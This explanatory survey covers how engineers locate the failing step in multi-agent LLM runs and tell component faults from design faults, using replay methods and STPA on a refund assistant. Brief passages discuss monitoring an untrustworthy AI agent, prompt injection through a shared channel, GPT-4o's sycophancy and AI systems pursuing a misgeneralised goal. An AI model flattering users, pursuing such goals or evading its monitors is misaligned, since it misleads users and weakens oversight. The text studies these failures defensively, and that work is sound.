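On all 184 runs of Who&When, the method found the exact step 49% to 53% of the time, depending on the model used. The same models found it only 15% to 18% of the time when they read the whole trace at once, and the best rival method reached 39% to 44%. How a model examines a trace can therefore matter more than which model is used.

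Results are much higher on another collection, Who&When Pro, at 76% to 80%, but reading the whole trace already achieves 68% to 72% there. Researchers made that collection by inserting errors, and inserted errors may be easier to spot than those agents make themselves.

In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) check a similar graph against a list of rules. One rule is that an action must match the purpose stated in the previous step. They report accuracies of up to 77.78% on the short runs of Who&When, but that figure counts any answer within three steps of the labelled one as correct. In a nine-step run, always naming the fifth step would score about 78% if errors were evenly spread, because seven of the nine steps are within three steps of it. The same configuration scored 32% when only the exact step counted. With GPT-5.1, the graph did no better than asking the model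 to go step by step.

Part of the shortfall is because Bi and colleagues look for the error with the greatest effect on the outcome, while the labels in Who&When usually mark the first mistake. Two tools may therefore score differently because they were built to find different errors.

### Replaying the run with one step changed

All the methods so far identify a suspected step. An investigator can test the suspicion by restoring the system to its state just before that step, changing the step and letting the agents continue. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automates this test. The tool divides a failed run into separate attempts at the task, uses a language model to identify a suspected error in each, and rewrites the plan or an instruction at that point. It then runs the system from there three times. If at least two of the three runs succeed, the tool counts the suspicion as confirmed.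 If the agents carry out the new instruction and still make little or no progress, it counts the suspicion as refuted.

In one run, the tool flagged a step where an agent had apparently failed to find a data file. The agent had already opened the file, and an instruction to open it made no difference, so the test correctly ruled out that step as the cause of the failure. On the harder tasks, however, 58% to 67% of the tests were inconclusive, mostly because the agents could not carry out the new instruction. One agent was told to jump to the bottom of a web page but had no tool for this, so it scrolled down a single screen. After the researchers added that tool and improved the handling of PDF files, three of the inconclusive cases became solvable.

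The changes turned about 18% of failed attempts into successes on the harder tasks, 28% on easier ones and 49% in a system for solving mathematics problems. These figures need a control that reruns the failed attempts without the changes. *MASIF* (2026) ran this control on failures of the same kind of mathematics system, using the same set of problems. Plain reruns turned 42.1% of the failures into successes, and correcting a suspected step brought no clear further benefit. Much of the 49% may therefore be luck on a second try, though the two studies may have used different models. In four of the seven settings that *MASIF* tested, correction helped substantially more than plain reruns.

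*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) scores a correction by replaying the run several times with the new action and, as a control, several times with the agent's original action, then subtracting the second success rate from the first. If the shop's agent succeeds in 16 of 20 runs after choosing the right order at step 3, and in 1 of 20 when it repeats its original choice, the correction scores 75 percentage points.

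They also limit the correction to a single action and delete any free text from it. Otherwise the diagnosing model could give the agent the answer, and that would repair almost any run, whichever step the model had chosen. Ma and colleagues don't limit their rewritten instructions in this way, so a run may succeed because the agent received extra help rather than because an error was removed.

Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failures in a simulated retailer's back office, where agents handled refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. The best model's corrections raised the success rate by 51 points, but the differences between models were too small to rank them. Every model left the same five failures unrepaired. The score counts any correction that works, so a model can score well by correcting a step that came after the earliest error.

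To replay a run, the engineer needs a saved copy of the system's state at each step, which an ordinary log of messages does not provide. Real payments and emails, unlike simulated refunds, are hard to undo, so the shop would have to replay its runs in a test copy of its systems.

### Measuring where the chance of success falls

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, extend replay to the whole run. They restart the agent from many points along a failed run, without changing anything, and record how often it succeeds from each. If *V*ₜ is the probability of success after step *t*, the loss at that step is

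Δₜ = *V*ₜ₋₁ − *V*ₜ.

In a failed run, the agent's chance of success ends at zero, so the losses at each step add up to its chance at the start. Each step's share of that total measures its responsibility for the failure. In the shop's trace, the agent might succeed in 70% of restarts from just before step 3 and 5% from just after it, so that step would account for nearly all the loss. Shen and colleagues call a run a cliff if one step accounts for at least half of the loss, and otherwise call it erosion. A run in which the chance falls from 80% to 60%, 40%, 20% and finally zero is erosion, because each step accounts for a quarter of the loss.

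The researchers built these curves for 47 failed attempts to fix software bugs and asked four OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, to name the first mistake in each run. Only 7 of the 188 answers matched the step with the largest loss. This comparison could mark a correct answer wrong, because the largest loss is an estimate. For a more direct test, the researchers measured the agent's chance of success immediately before and after 95 of the steps the models had named. The measured chance did not fall at 64 of them. With as few as 16 restarts on each side, the test could easily miss a small fall, but only four of the steps showed a fall of 20 percentage points or more.

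Astra also found a mistake in eight of ten successful runs. Those mistakes may have been real, but they were harmless. A model that only reads the trace has trouble telling a harmless mistake from a fatal one. Starting the task afresh at the point where the measured chance of success had collapsed raised the expected success rate from 44% to 57%. Starting afresh at the step a model had identified did not help.

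This method is the most informative but takes by far the most compute, averaging 331 restarts per failed run. The restored state must also match the original exactly, and about a quarter of the runs failed that check because their output contained values that changed every time.

### How far people agree

Most of the accuracy figures above depend on labels from human experts, who also find the task hard. The three experts who labeled Who&When spent 84 hours on 184 runs, or about 27 minutes per run. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels and settled the doubtful ones by discussion.

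Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of these labels and considered 14 uncertain, some for more than one reason. In nine runs, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own error. In five, two agents both contributed to the failure. For example, one told another to click a button that did not exist, and the second clicked something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 matched 53% of the labels that the reviewers considered certain and 7% of the uncertain ones, so its average score depends partly on the quality of the labels.

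In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently review 289 runs and mark every step they thought had caused the failure. The experts differed in up to about 60% of cases. They sometimes disagreed because they had different ideas of a good strategy. For example, one expert expected the agents to search the web first, while another thought it acceptable to start by writing code. In Shen and colleagues' study, a human annotator and Claude Opus 5.5, working from the same pages, chose the same answer for 15 of 30 failed runs.

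In and colleagues conclude that models seemed bad at this task largely because tests accepted only one answer. Their models did much better when the researchers sampled several answers and compared them with everything the experts had marked. This explains only some of the low scores, because models still did badly when Shen and colleagues judged them against the agent's measured chances of success instead of human labels. Their human annotator also had difficulty. Of the 10 steps they tested from the annotator's labels, 5 did not lower the agent's chances.

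### Several decisive steps, or none

The definition of a decisive error assumes that one correction is enough to repair a run. Often there are several such corrections, and Ma and colleagues found that changes at different points could independently repair the same run. Choosing the earliest step determines which one is labelled decisive, but not which one to repair. *DCFA* (2026) argues that the decisive error is the most useful place to intervene. In the shop's trace, however, better instructions for step 3 would prevent only one kind of mistake, while checking the order against the customer's message just before the refusal would catch a wrong order whatever its cause.

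In other runs, no single correction works. Suppose the agent chooses the wrong order and also retrieves an outdated policy that allows only 10 days for returns. If an engineer corrects only the order, the agent still refuses because 14 days is too long. If the engineer corrects only the policy, the agent refuses because the wrong order is 45 days old. The agent issues the refund only when both are corrected. An engineer who tests one step at a time would wrongly rule out both steps, and if the agent continues by itself after each correction, the run has no decisive error. The engineer can instead narrow down the possible steps with one of the methods that take less work, then test the most likely ones in pairs.

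*CARE* (2026), which describes a system for improving customer-service agents, keeps a "multi-cause or unknown" label for failures that replay can't trace to a single cause. This is better than assigning every failure just one cause, because a developer who retrains a model on a wrong diagnosis may teach it to work around a broken tool.

A method that must name a step cannot name a missing check, because the trace contains only steps that took place. In the shop's team of three agents, the first agent's summary left out that the headphones were broken, and no agent compared the final reply with the customer's message. The method will probably pick the summary, and correcting it would have prevented the failure. But the next summary may leave out something else, and the team will still have no check to catch it.

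Some repair tools can handle a failure caused by a missing step because they change the system as well as the run. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists missing input verification as a cause of failure, and its tool can insert a new step into a workflow. An engineer can test a suspected gap in a similar way, by running the original request again with and without the added check. If the failures stop when the check is present, its absence contributed to them, even though no line of the original trace was wrong.

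## Deciding between a faulty component and a faulty design

An engineer who knows which step went wrong still has to decide what to repair. If the shop's assistant relied on an old policy page, the shop could change its retrieval software, delete the page, or set up a procedure for deleting old pages. The right choice depends on whether a part is defective or the parts are badly arranged. Safety engineers faced the same decision with aircraft and power stations long before language models existed, and their methods carry over fairly well.

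### How each part can break

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list what each part of a system is supposed to do, work out how each function can go wrong, and record the cause and effect of each failure. For the shop's retrieval step, one entry might be "fetches an outdated page", where the cause is that nobody deleted the page and the effect is a wrong return period. Li and colleagues borrowed the term "failure mode" from safety engineering, but they could not apply FMEA to their 499 incidents because public reports don't describe a system's components.

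A fault tree works in the other direction, from an unwanted outcome back to the events that could produce it. The engineer joins these events with "and" and "or". Suppose a second model reviews the assistant's replies. A wrong reply reaches a customer if either retrieval supplies the wrong page (2% of questions) or the model misreads the right one (1%), and the reviewer then misses the mistake (10%). The failure rate is therefore about 3% × 10%, or 0.3%.

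This multiplication assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to miss either kind of mistake. If the reviewer checks replies against the same wrong page, it will approve all the replies based on that page, and the failure rate will be about 2.1%, seven times as high. An engineer can add the shared page to the tree only after noticing that it is shared.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) argues that both methods depend on studying parts separately and then combining the results. This works if the parts behave the same way alone as they do together, but in software-heavy systems they often don't. One of its examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which had to shut off its descent engines as soon as it landed. Sensors on its legs were meant to detect the landing, but they also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, but the software's requirements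 didn't mention them. Although no part had broken, the software treated the signals as a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

Nancy Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), covers such cases by treating safety as a problem of control. An accident happens when the people, programs and organisations that control a process fail to keep it within safe limits, and a broken part is one possible reason. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a method for applying the model before an accident happens. According to the handbook, comparisons showed that STPA found every scenario the older methods found and many more, and cost less. Because Leveson developed the model, independent support for this claim would be more convincing.

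### STPA on the refund assistant

STPA has four steps. In the first, the shop lists the losses it wants to prevent, such as paying money it doesn't owe or keeping money it owes a customer. It then lists hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in bad enough conditions. Here the hazards are that the shop refunds an order its policy excludes, or refuses to refund one its policy covers. The shop then restates each hazard as a constraint that forbids it, such as "the shop must not refund an order that its policy excludes". A hazard should not name a part of the system, because that would limit the search for causes too early.

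In the second step, the analyst maps who controls what and what information comes back. The shop's staff control the assistant through the system prompt and policy documents, and the assistant controls the payment program by sending it requests. Order records, confirmations and complaints are the feedback. Each controller acts on a process model, a possibly incorrect representation of what it controls. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) describes a computer that disables a spacecraft's thruster in flight because its process model wrongly indicates that the craft is on the ground.

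In the third step, the analyst considers four ways each control action could be unsafe. The table shows this for two of the assistant's possible actions.

| Way of being unsafe | Start a refund | Block refunds on an account |
|---|---|---|
| The controller doesn't take the action | The order qualifies, but the assistant starts no refund | A thief is using the account, but the assistant doesn't block it |
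| The controller takes the action | The assistant refunds an order that is too old | The assistant blocks an honest customer |
| The action comes too early, too late or out of order | The assistant starts the refund before it checks the order date | The block starts after the thief has the money |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | Does not apply | The block continues after staff have cleared the customer |

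The last row applies only to actions that continue over time, and a refund is a single event.

In the fourth step of STPA, the analyst works out why each unsafe action might happen and why a safe action might not be carried out. Suppose the assistant starts a refund, but the payment program is busy and confirms it late. The assistant's instructions tell it to retry any request that gets no answer within ten seconds, so it sends another and the customer gets two refunds. The payment program carried out two valid requests, and the model followed its instructions. A late confirmation is only a minor delay by itself, and an engineer doing an FMEA might list it as one. An analyst using STPA is more likely to consider the delay together with the retry instruction, and could then require the payment program to refuse a second refund for the same order.

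*Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) documents such problems in practice. It sorted 150 incidents by the component boundary where each began, and attributed 10 to timeouts that spread from one tool to other parts of the system and 9 to endless retries or deadlocks. In 24 incidents, the problem began where components were joined, for example because one misread another's data format. The incidents came from public reports on 12 open-source projects and from private company reports, so the proportions may not hold for other systems.

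STPA takes a lot of work, and Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues built a tool that shares it with language models, described in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026). An ordinary program creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, action and type of unsafe control action, and a model must fill it in or explain why it doesn't apply. The tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. The researchers also applied STPA to the tool itself and found hazards such as sending out a report that still contains known errors. They point out that such faults are in the software around the model, not in any particular model.

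Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to a published scenario in which an AI company uses an agent of uncertain trustworthiness for its own research, while people and other models check the agent's work. Mylius focused on the possible loss of the company's intellectual property and examined four unsafe control actions in detail. Possible causes included a bug in a function that resets the agent's memory, the lack of any check that the reset had worked, a human reviewer who could be misled, and security staff without the authority to shut the system down when research managers objected. Only the bug is clearly a component fault, and tests of the model alone would not have revealed the security staff's lack of authority.

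The analysis covers one hypothetical system, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes. Mylius also cites some practical evidence from a trial at Google, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a service. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This estimate relies on hindsight, and one of the trial's two authors also co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, but it suggests that the method can be worth the effort.

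### Three tests

STPA produces a list of possible causes. To find out which one produced an actual failure, an engineer can run three tests in order.

To check whether a component is faulty, the engineer runs it alone on the recorded input and compares its output with its specification. If the shop's search program is supposed to skip pages marked as superseded but returns one, the program is faulty.

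Language models rarely come with a precise specification, so the shop may have to write one. The specification might require the model to give the right decision in at least 99% of runs when it receives the current policy. One wrong answer then doesn't prove that the component is faulty, because the specification allows one error in a hundred runs. If the shop can't accept that error rate, it needs a stricter specification or a separate check. A model that is wrong in 12 of 100 runs is unfit for this job, even if its developer never promised better accuracy.

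**Does replacing the part with a correct version remove the failure?** An engineer can often test this without building a better part, by correcting the existing part's output. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016) studied an image-captioning system in which one component detected what was in the picture, another wrote possible captions, and a third ranked them. People corrected one component's output, and the study fed the correction back into the running system to measure its effect on the final caption. The shop can do the same by giving the model the right passage by hand.

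Sometimes the failure continues after the component is replaced. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose rudder pedals kept breaking. New pedals broke too, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. The simulator didn't show the nose dipping slightly as an aircraft stops, so pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to. The best remedy was to change the simulator's software.

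Even a successful replacement doesn't prove that the original part was faulty, because a better part can compensate for a problem elsewhere. A stronger model might ignore the old policy page because of its date, but the page would still be in the document store. The engineer should therefore test the part against its own specification before replacing it.

If every part passes, the fault may lie in the specification, an interaction between parts or a missing check. To test the specification, the engineer asks whoever is responsible for the system what should have happened and compares the answer with the written requirements. *OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 recent models on 31 planning problems from paid consulting projects. The models more often misinterpreted the problem or set it up wrongly, for example by leaving out one of the client's constraints, than made errors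 in writing or delivering the program. Program errors were the largest category for only two models, and made up about a third of those models' errors. When the setup is wrong, a program can meet its specification and still carry out the wrong plan. Whether this is a component fault depends on whether the component is taken to include the model that wrote the specification.

To test for an interaction, the engineer changes what a part is combined with. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) tested the same models on the same tasks in different harnesses. One harness, OpenHands, ends a run after several identical failed actions. It ended 55 runs this way, and in 48 of them the model Kimi kept sending an edit request without the required content. On a task about payments, Kimi completed its design but then sent the same bad request four times, and the harness stopped it before it wrote any code. The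 same design succeeded in two other harnesses. Kimi made a mistake, but the stopping rule turned it into a complete failure. In the pairs of runs the researchers examined closely, the decisive difference was usually whether the harness gave the model useful feedback about an error.

The test for a missing check is to add one, but the new check may need information that the rest of the system lacks. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that if a correct run and a faulty run leave identical records, no monitor that reads only those records can judge both correctly, so adding more monitors of the same kind doesn't help. If the shop's reviewer sees only the old policy page and the reply, it can't tell that the page is out of date, and the shop would have to give it a list of current pages.

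### An experiment on 200 refund questions

When retrieval or the model might be at fault, the engineer should replace each one separately and then both together. *When Agents Fail* (2026) recommends the same comparisons for models and harnesses, because a failure can come from a particular pairing of the two.

Suppose the shop has 200 refund questions with known answers. It asks the assistant each question ten times and counts the question as a failure if most of the answers are wrong. The assistant fails 60 questions. The table shows how many it fails after each change.

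| | Original model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Shop's own retrieval | 60 | 52 |
| Correct passages supplied by hand | 24 | 18 |

Supplying correct passages removes 36 failures with the original model (60 − 24) and 34 with the stronger one (52 − 18), so retrieval accounts for 34 to 36 failures. Switching to the stronger model removes 8 failures with the shop's own retrieval (60 − 52) and 6 with correct passages (24 − 18), so the model accounts for 6 to 8.

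The retrieval change alone removes 36 failures and the model change alone removes 8, but both together remove 42 rather than 44. If neither change causes new failures, at least two of the failures can be fixed by either change alone, and adding the separate effects counts them twice. An engineer who needs one figure for each cause can average the effect of each change alone with its effect when added after the other. This gives 35 for retrieval (the average of 36 and 34) and 7 for the model (the average of 8 and 6), which add up to 42.

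As with reworded questions, the engineer should compare the results question by question. If the stronger model fixed eight questions and broke none, luck would be an unlikely explanation. If it fixed 20 and broke 12, the number of failures would also fall by eight, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in five.

The order of repairs also affects how serious each cause looks. Before any repair, the stronger model would fix 8 of 60 failures, or 13%. After the retrieval repair, it would fix 6 of 24, or 25%, although the original model is no worse than before. *Three Roles, One Model* (2026) reports a similar effect. Improving the software around a small model raised the share of failures due to reasoning and planning from 26.4% to 34.2%, which the paper attributes to the removal of mechanical failures that had hidden the model's own weaknesses.

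The experiment shows that most of the failures came from the supplied passages, but it does not show why those passages were wrong. The engineer still has to test the retrieval software separately, because if nobody had marked the old page as superseded, the software may have met its specification.

That leaves 18 questions that the assistant gets wrong even with a stronger model and the right passages. In each trace, the model received the same two current documents. The returns policy allows 30 days from purchase, but the delivery terms, written by another department, allow 30 days from delivery. In all 18 cases, the customer had bought the item more than 30 days earlier but received it less than 30 days earlier. The assistant followed the delivery terms, but the answer key was based on the returns policy.

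To confirm the cause, the engineer removes the delivery terms from the input and reruns the 18 questions. If the assistant refuses the refunds, then approves them again when the engineer restores the terms, the contradiction is the cause. A manager then has to decide which date counts. If the manager chooses the delivery date, the assistant's 18 answers were right and the answer key was wrong.

These 18 failures are a design problem, because the shop's requirements contradicted each other and nobody had the job of comparing them. An even better model might detect the contradiction and transfer the customer to staff, but it couldn't determine which date the shop intended.

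### What different authors mean by design

Researchers mean different things by "design", so their figures for design failures are not comparable. Li and colleagues define design-related failures as those that neither safety features nor a better implementation of the model can fix, such as problems with data collection and resource demands. By this definition, training an image generator on artists' work without their consent is a design failure even if the generator works perfectly.

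In MAST, a taxonomy of failures in teams of agents, the "system design" group includes agents that disobey the task's requirements or act outside their role. These two modes make up 13.3 of the group's 44.2 percentage points. If the instructions were clear, such disobedience looks more like a fault in the model. When Cemri and colleagues changed only the model, the number of failures in this group changed by 39%, so the model also affects failures labeled "system design". Ishfaq and Melo cite MAST as evidence that most failures come from specification and coordination rather than weak models, but MAST can't support that conclusion because it doesn't identify causes.

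The table shows how three approaches would probably classify the same cases.

| Case | Li and colleagues | MAST | The three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer trains an image generator on pictures without consent | Design | Not covered | No failure, if the generator works as required |
| An agent ignores a clear instruction | Development and evaluation | System design | Component fault, if it happens more often than the specification allows |
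| Two current policies contradict each other | Development and evaluation, as a hallucination | No matching category | Design-level problem |

### Would better models be enough?

One objection is that design problems may disappear as models improve. In the software-repair results compared by the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the harness. The newer Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%, so the choice of harness seemed to matter much less. *Harness Engineering* (2026) notes that a deliberately minimal harness has reached about 74% on a standard test of this kind. A possible explanation, suggested in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), is that stronger models increasingly work out for themselves the procedures that developers used to supply.

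The survey's figures probably exaggerate the change. The range for the older model covers six harnesses, while the range for the newer models covers only three and may leave out the weakest harnesses. Software-repair tests also have fixed goals, so they provide little evidence of how a model would handle contradictory policies.

Other comparisons find that both the model and the harness matter. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), scores differed by 16.8 percentage points across 12 models in the same harness, but by 4.9 to 7.2 points across harnesses with the same model. These ranges depend on how varied the chosen models and harnesses were. *Failure as a Process* (2026) tested 21 combinations of model and harness on programming tasks, found success rates from 19% to 45%, and concluded that both the model and the harness had a substantial effect.

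A design can also prevent a model from doing things it is capable of. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five harnesses that used the same older model, GPT-4o, on 300 software problems. The best harness solved 147 and the five together solved 184, so the model could solve 37 problems that the best harness did not. Some of the 37 may be due to luck, since five attempts with identical harnesses would also usually solve more problems than one.

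*PublicAgent* (2025), a study of agents that analyse public data, provides more direct evidence against the objection. Dividing the work among specialised agents helped the strongest model tested, GPT-OSS-120B, about as much as the weaker ones, though that model is far behind today's leading models. Kim and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect some loss to remain whenever agents divide a task, because each must compress what it knows into messages. They call this a "coordination tax". A better model may write better messages, but it would still have to omit some of what it knows.

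A good enough model might be able to repair the design itself. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers gave Claude Fable 5 the logs of failed pilot runs and asked it to improve the software around the agent. The model relied too heavily on a single run and made broad changes, none of which seemed to address the fundamental problems. This is weak evidence about future models, because it was one attempt with a model that Anthropic has since improved.

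Better models seem to reduce problems caused by vague instructions and awkward tools, because the models can work around them. They help much less when the system doesn't provide necessary information or has contradictory requirements. A developer can verify this by repeating the crossed comparison with each new model. If a check no longer prevents any failures in a large enough test, it may be safe to remove.

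The opposite mistake is to blame the model for every wrong output and leave the rest of the system unchanged. Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 refund requests a month and gets 99% right. The 100 wrong decisions are the model's errors, but the shop knew the error rate when it connected the model to the payment program. The same date check that limits injected refunds could stop many of these errors with little extra work. If the shop left that check out, it could not fairly blame the model alone.

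Test scores can lead readers to blame a component for a flaw in the design. In *Finding the Right Fit*, provider errors cut off some of Kimi's replies in 25 of its 62 runs in one harness. The scoring treats such interruptions as failures, so a reader could easily blame Kimi. The researchers attribute these failures to the harness, which should have been able to recover.

Blaming the design can also go too far, because a critic can think of a missing check that would have stopped almost any error. It is fairer to call the missing check a design-level problem only if the developer could have foreseen the need for it and the harm it would have prevented outweighed the burden of including it.

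### Hard cases

When training rewards the wrong behaviour, whether the fault is in a component or the design depends on whose system the investigator is examining. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o came from training that ran correctly on badly balanced reward signals, so for OpenAI it was a design fault in the training process. For a business that rented the model, the model was a faulty component. The business couldn't change the reward signals, but it could switch to another model.

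A model can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *The Ineliminable Anchor* cites experiments in which AI systems kept their navigation skills in a changed environment, but pursued something that had only coincided with the reward during training. To distinguish this from a mistaken reward, a developer can score the unwanted behaviour with the original reward signal. If the behaviour scores well, the reward is wrong; if it scores badly, the reward may be fine, and the training needs more varied situations in which pursuing the accidental goal does not achieve the intended one.

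Prompt injection is mainly a design-level problem, because a language model receives instructions and documents through the same channel. The model may also have a component fault. If its developer specifies that it resists 99% of a set of known attacks, but it resists only 90%, it fails its specification. A replacement that met the specification would reduce successful attacks, but the shared channel would remain. Tetteh and colleagues found the same weakness in their own tool, where someone could steer the analysis by tampering with the description of a system. They responded with a rule that the tool must treat such descriptions as untrusted.

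The hardest cases involve people who rely on an AI system without checking its output. The Australian government published a report by the consulting firm Deloitte that contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor*, the mistake came to light only after a university researcher alerted the media. Nobody could have recognised it from the report alone, but the firm's staff could have looked up the judgment. If the firm's procedures required this check, a person failed to do it, which is the human equivalent of a component fault. If not, the design was at fault because the process lacked a necessary check.

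A customer of the shop is in a weaker position because she doesn't know the policy and may have no reason to doubt a confident answer. If the shop relies on her to catch mistakes, it should test whether customers can. It could show volunteers a mixture of right and wrong replies, each with a link to the policy, and count how many errors they notice. If they miss most of the errors, the shop needs a check that doesn't depend on customers.
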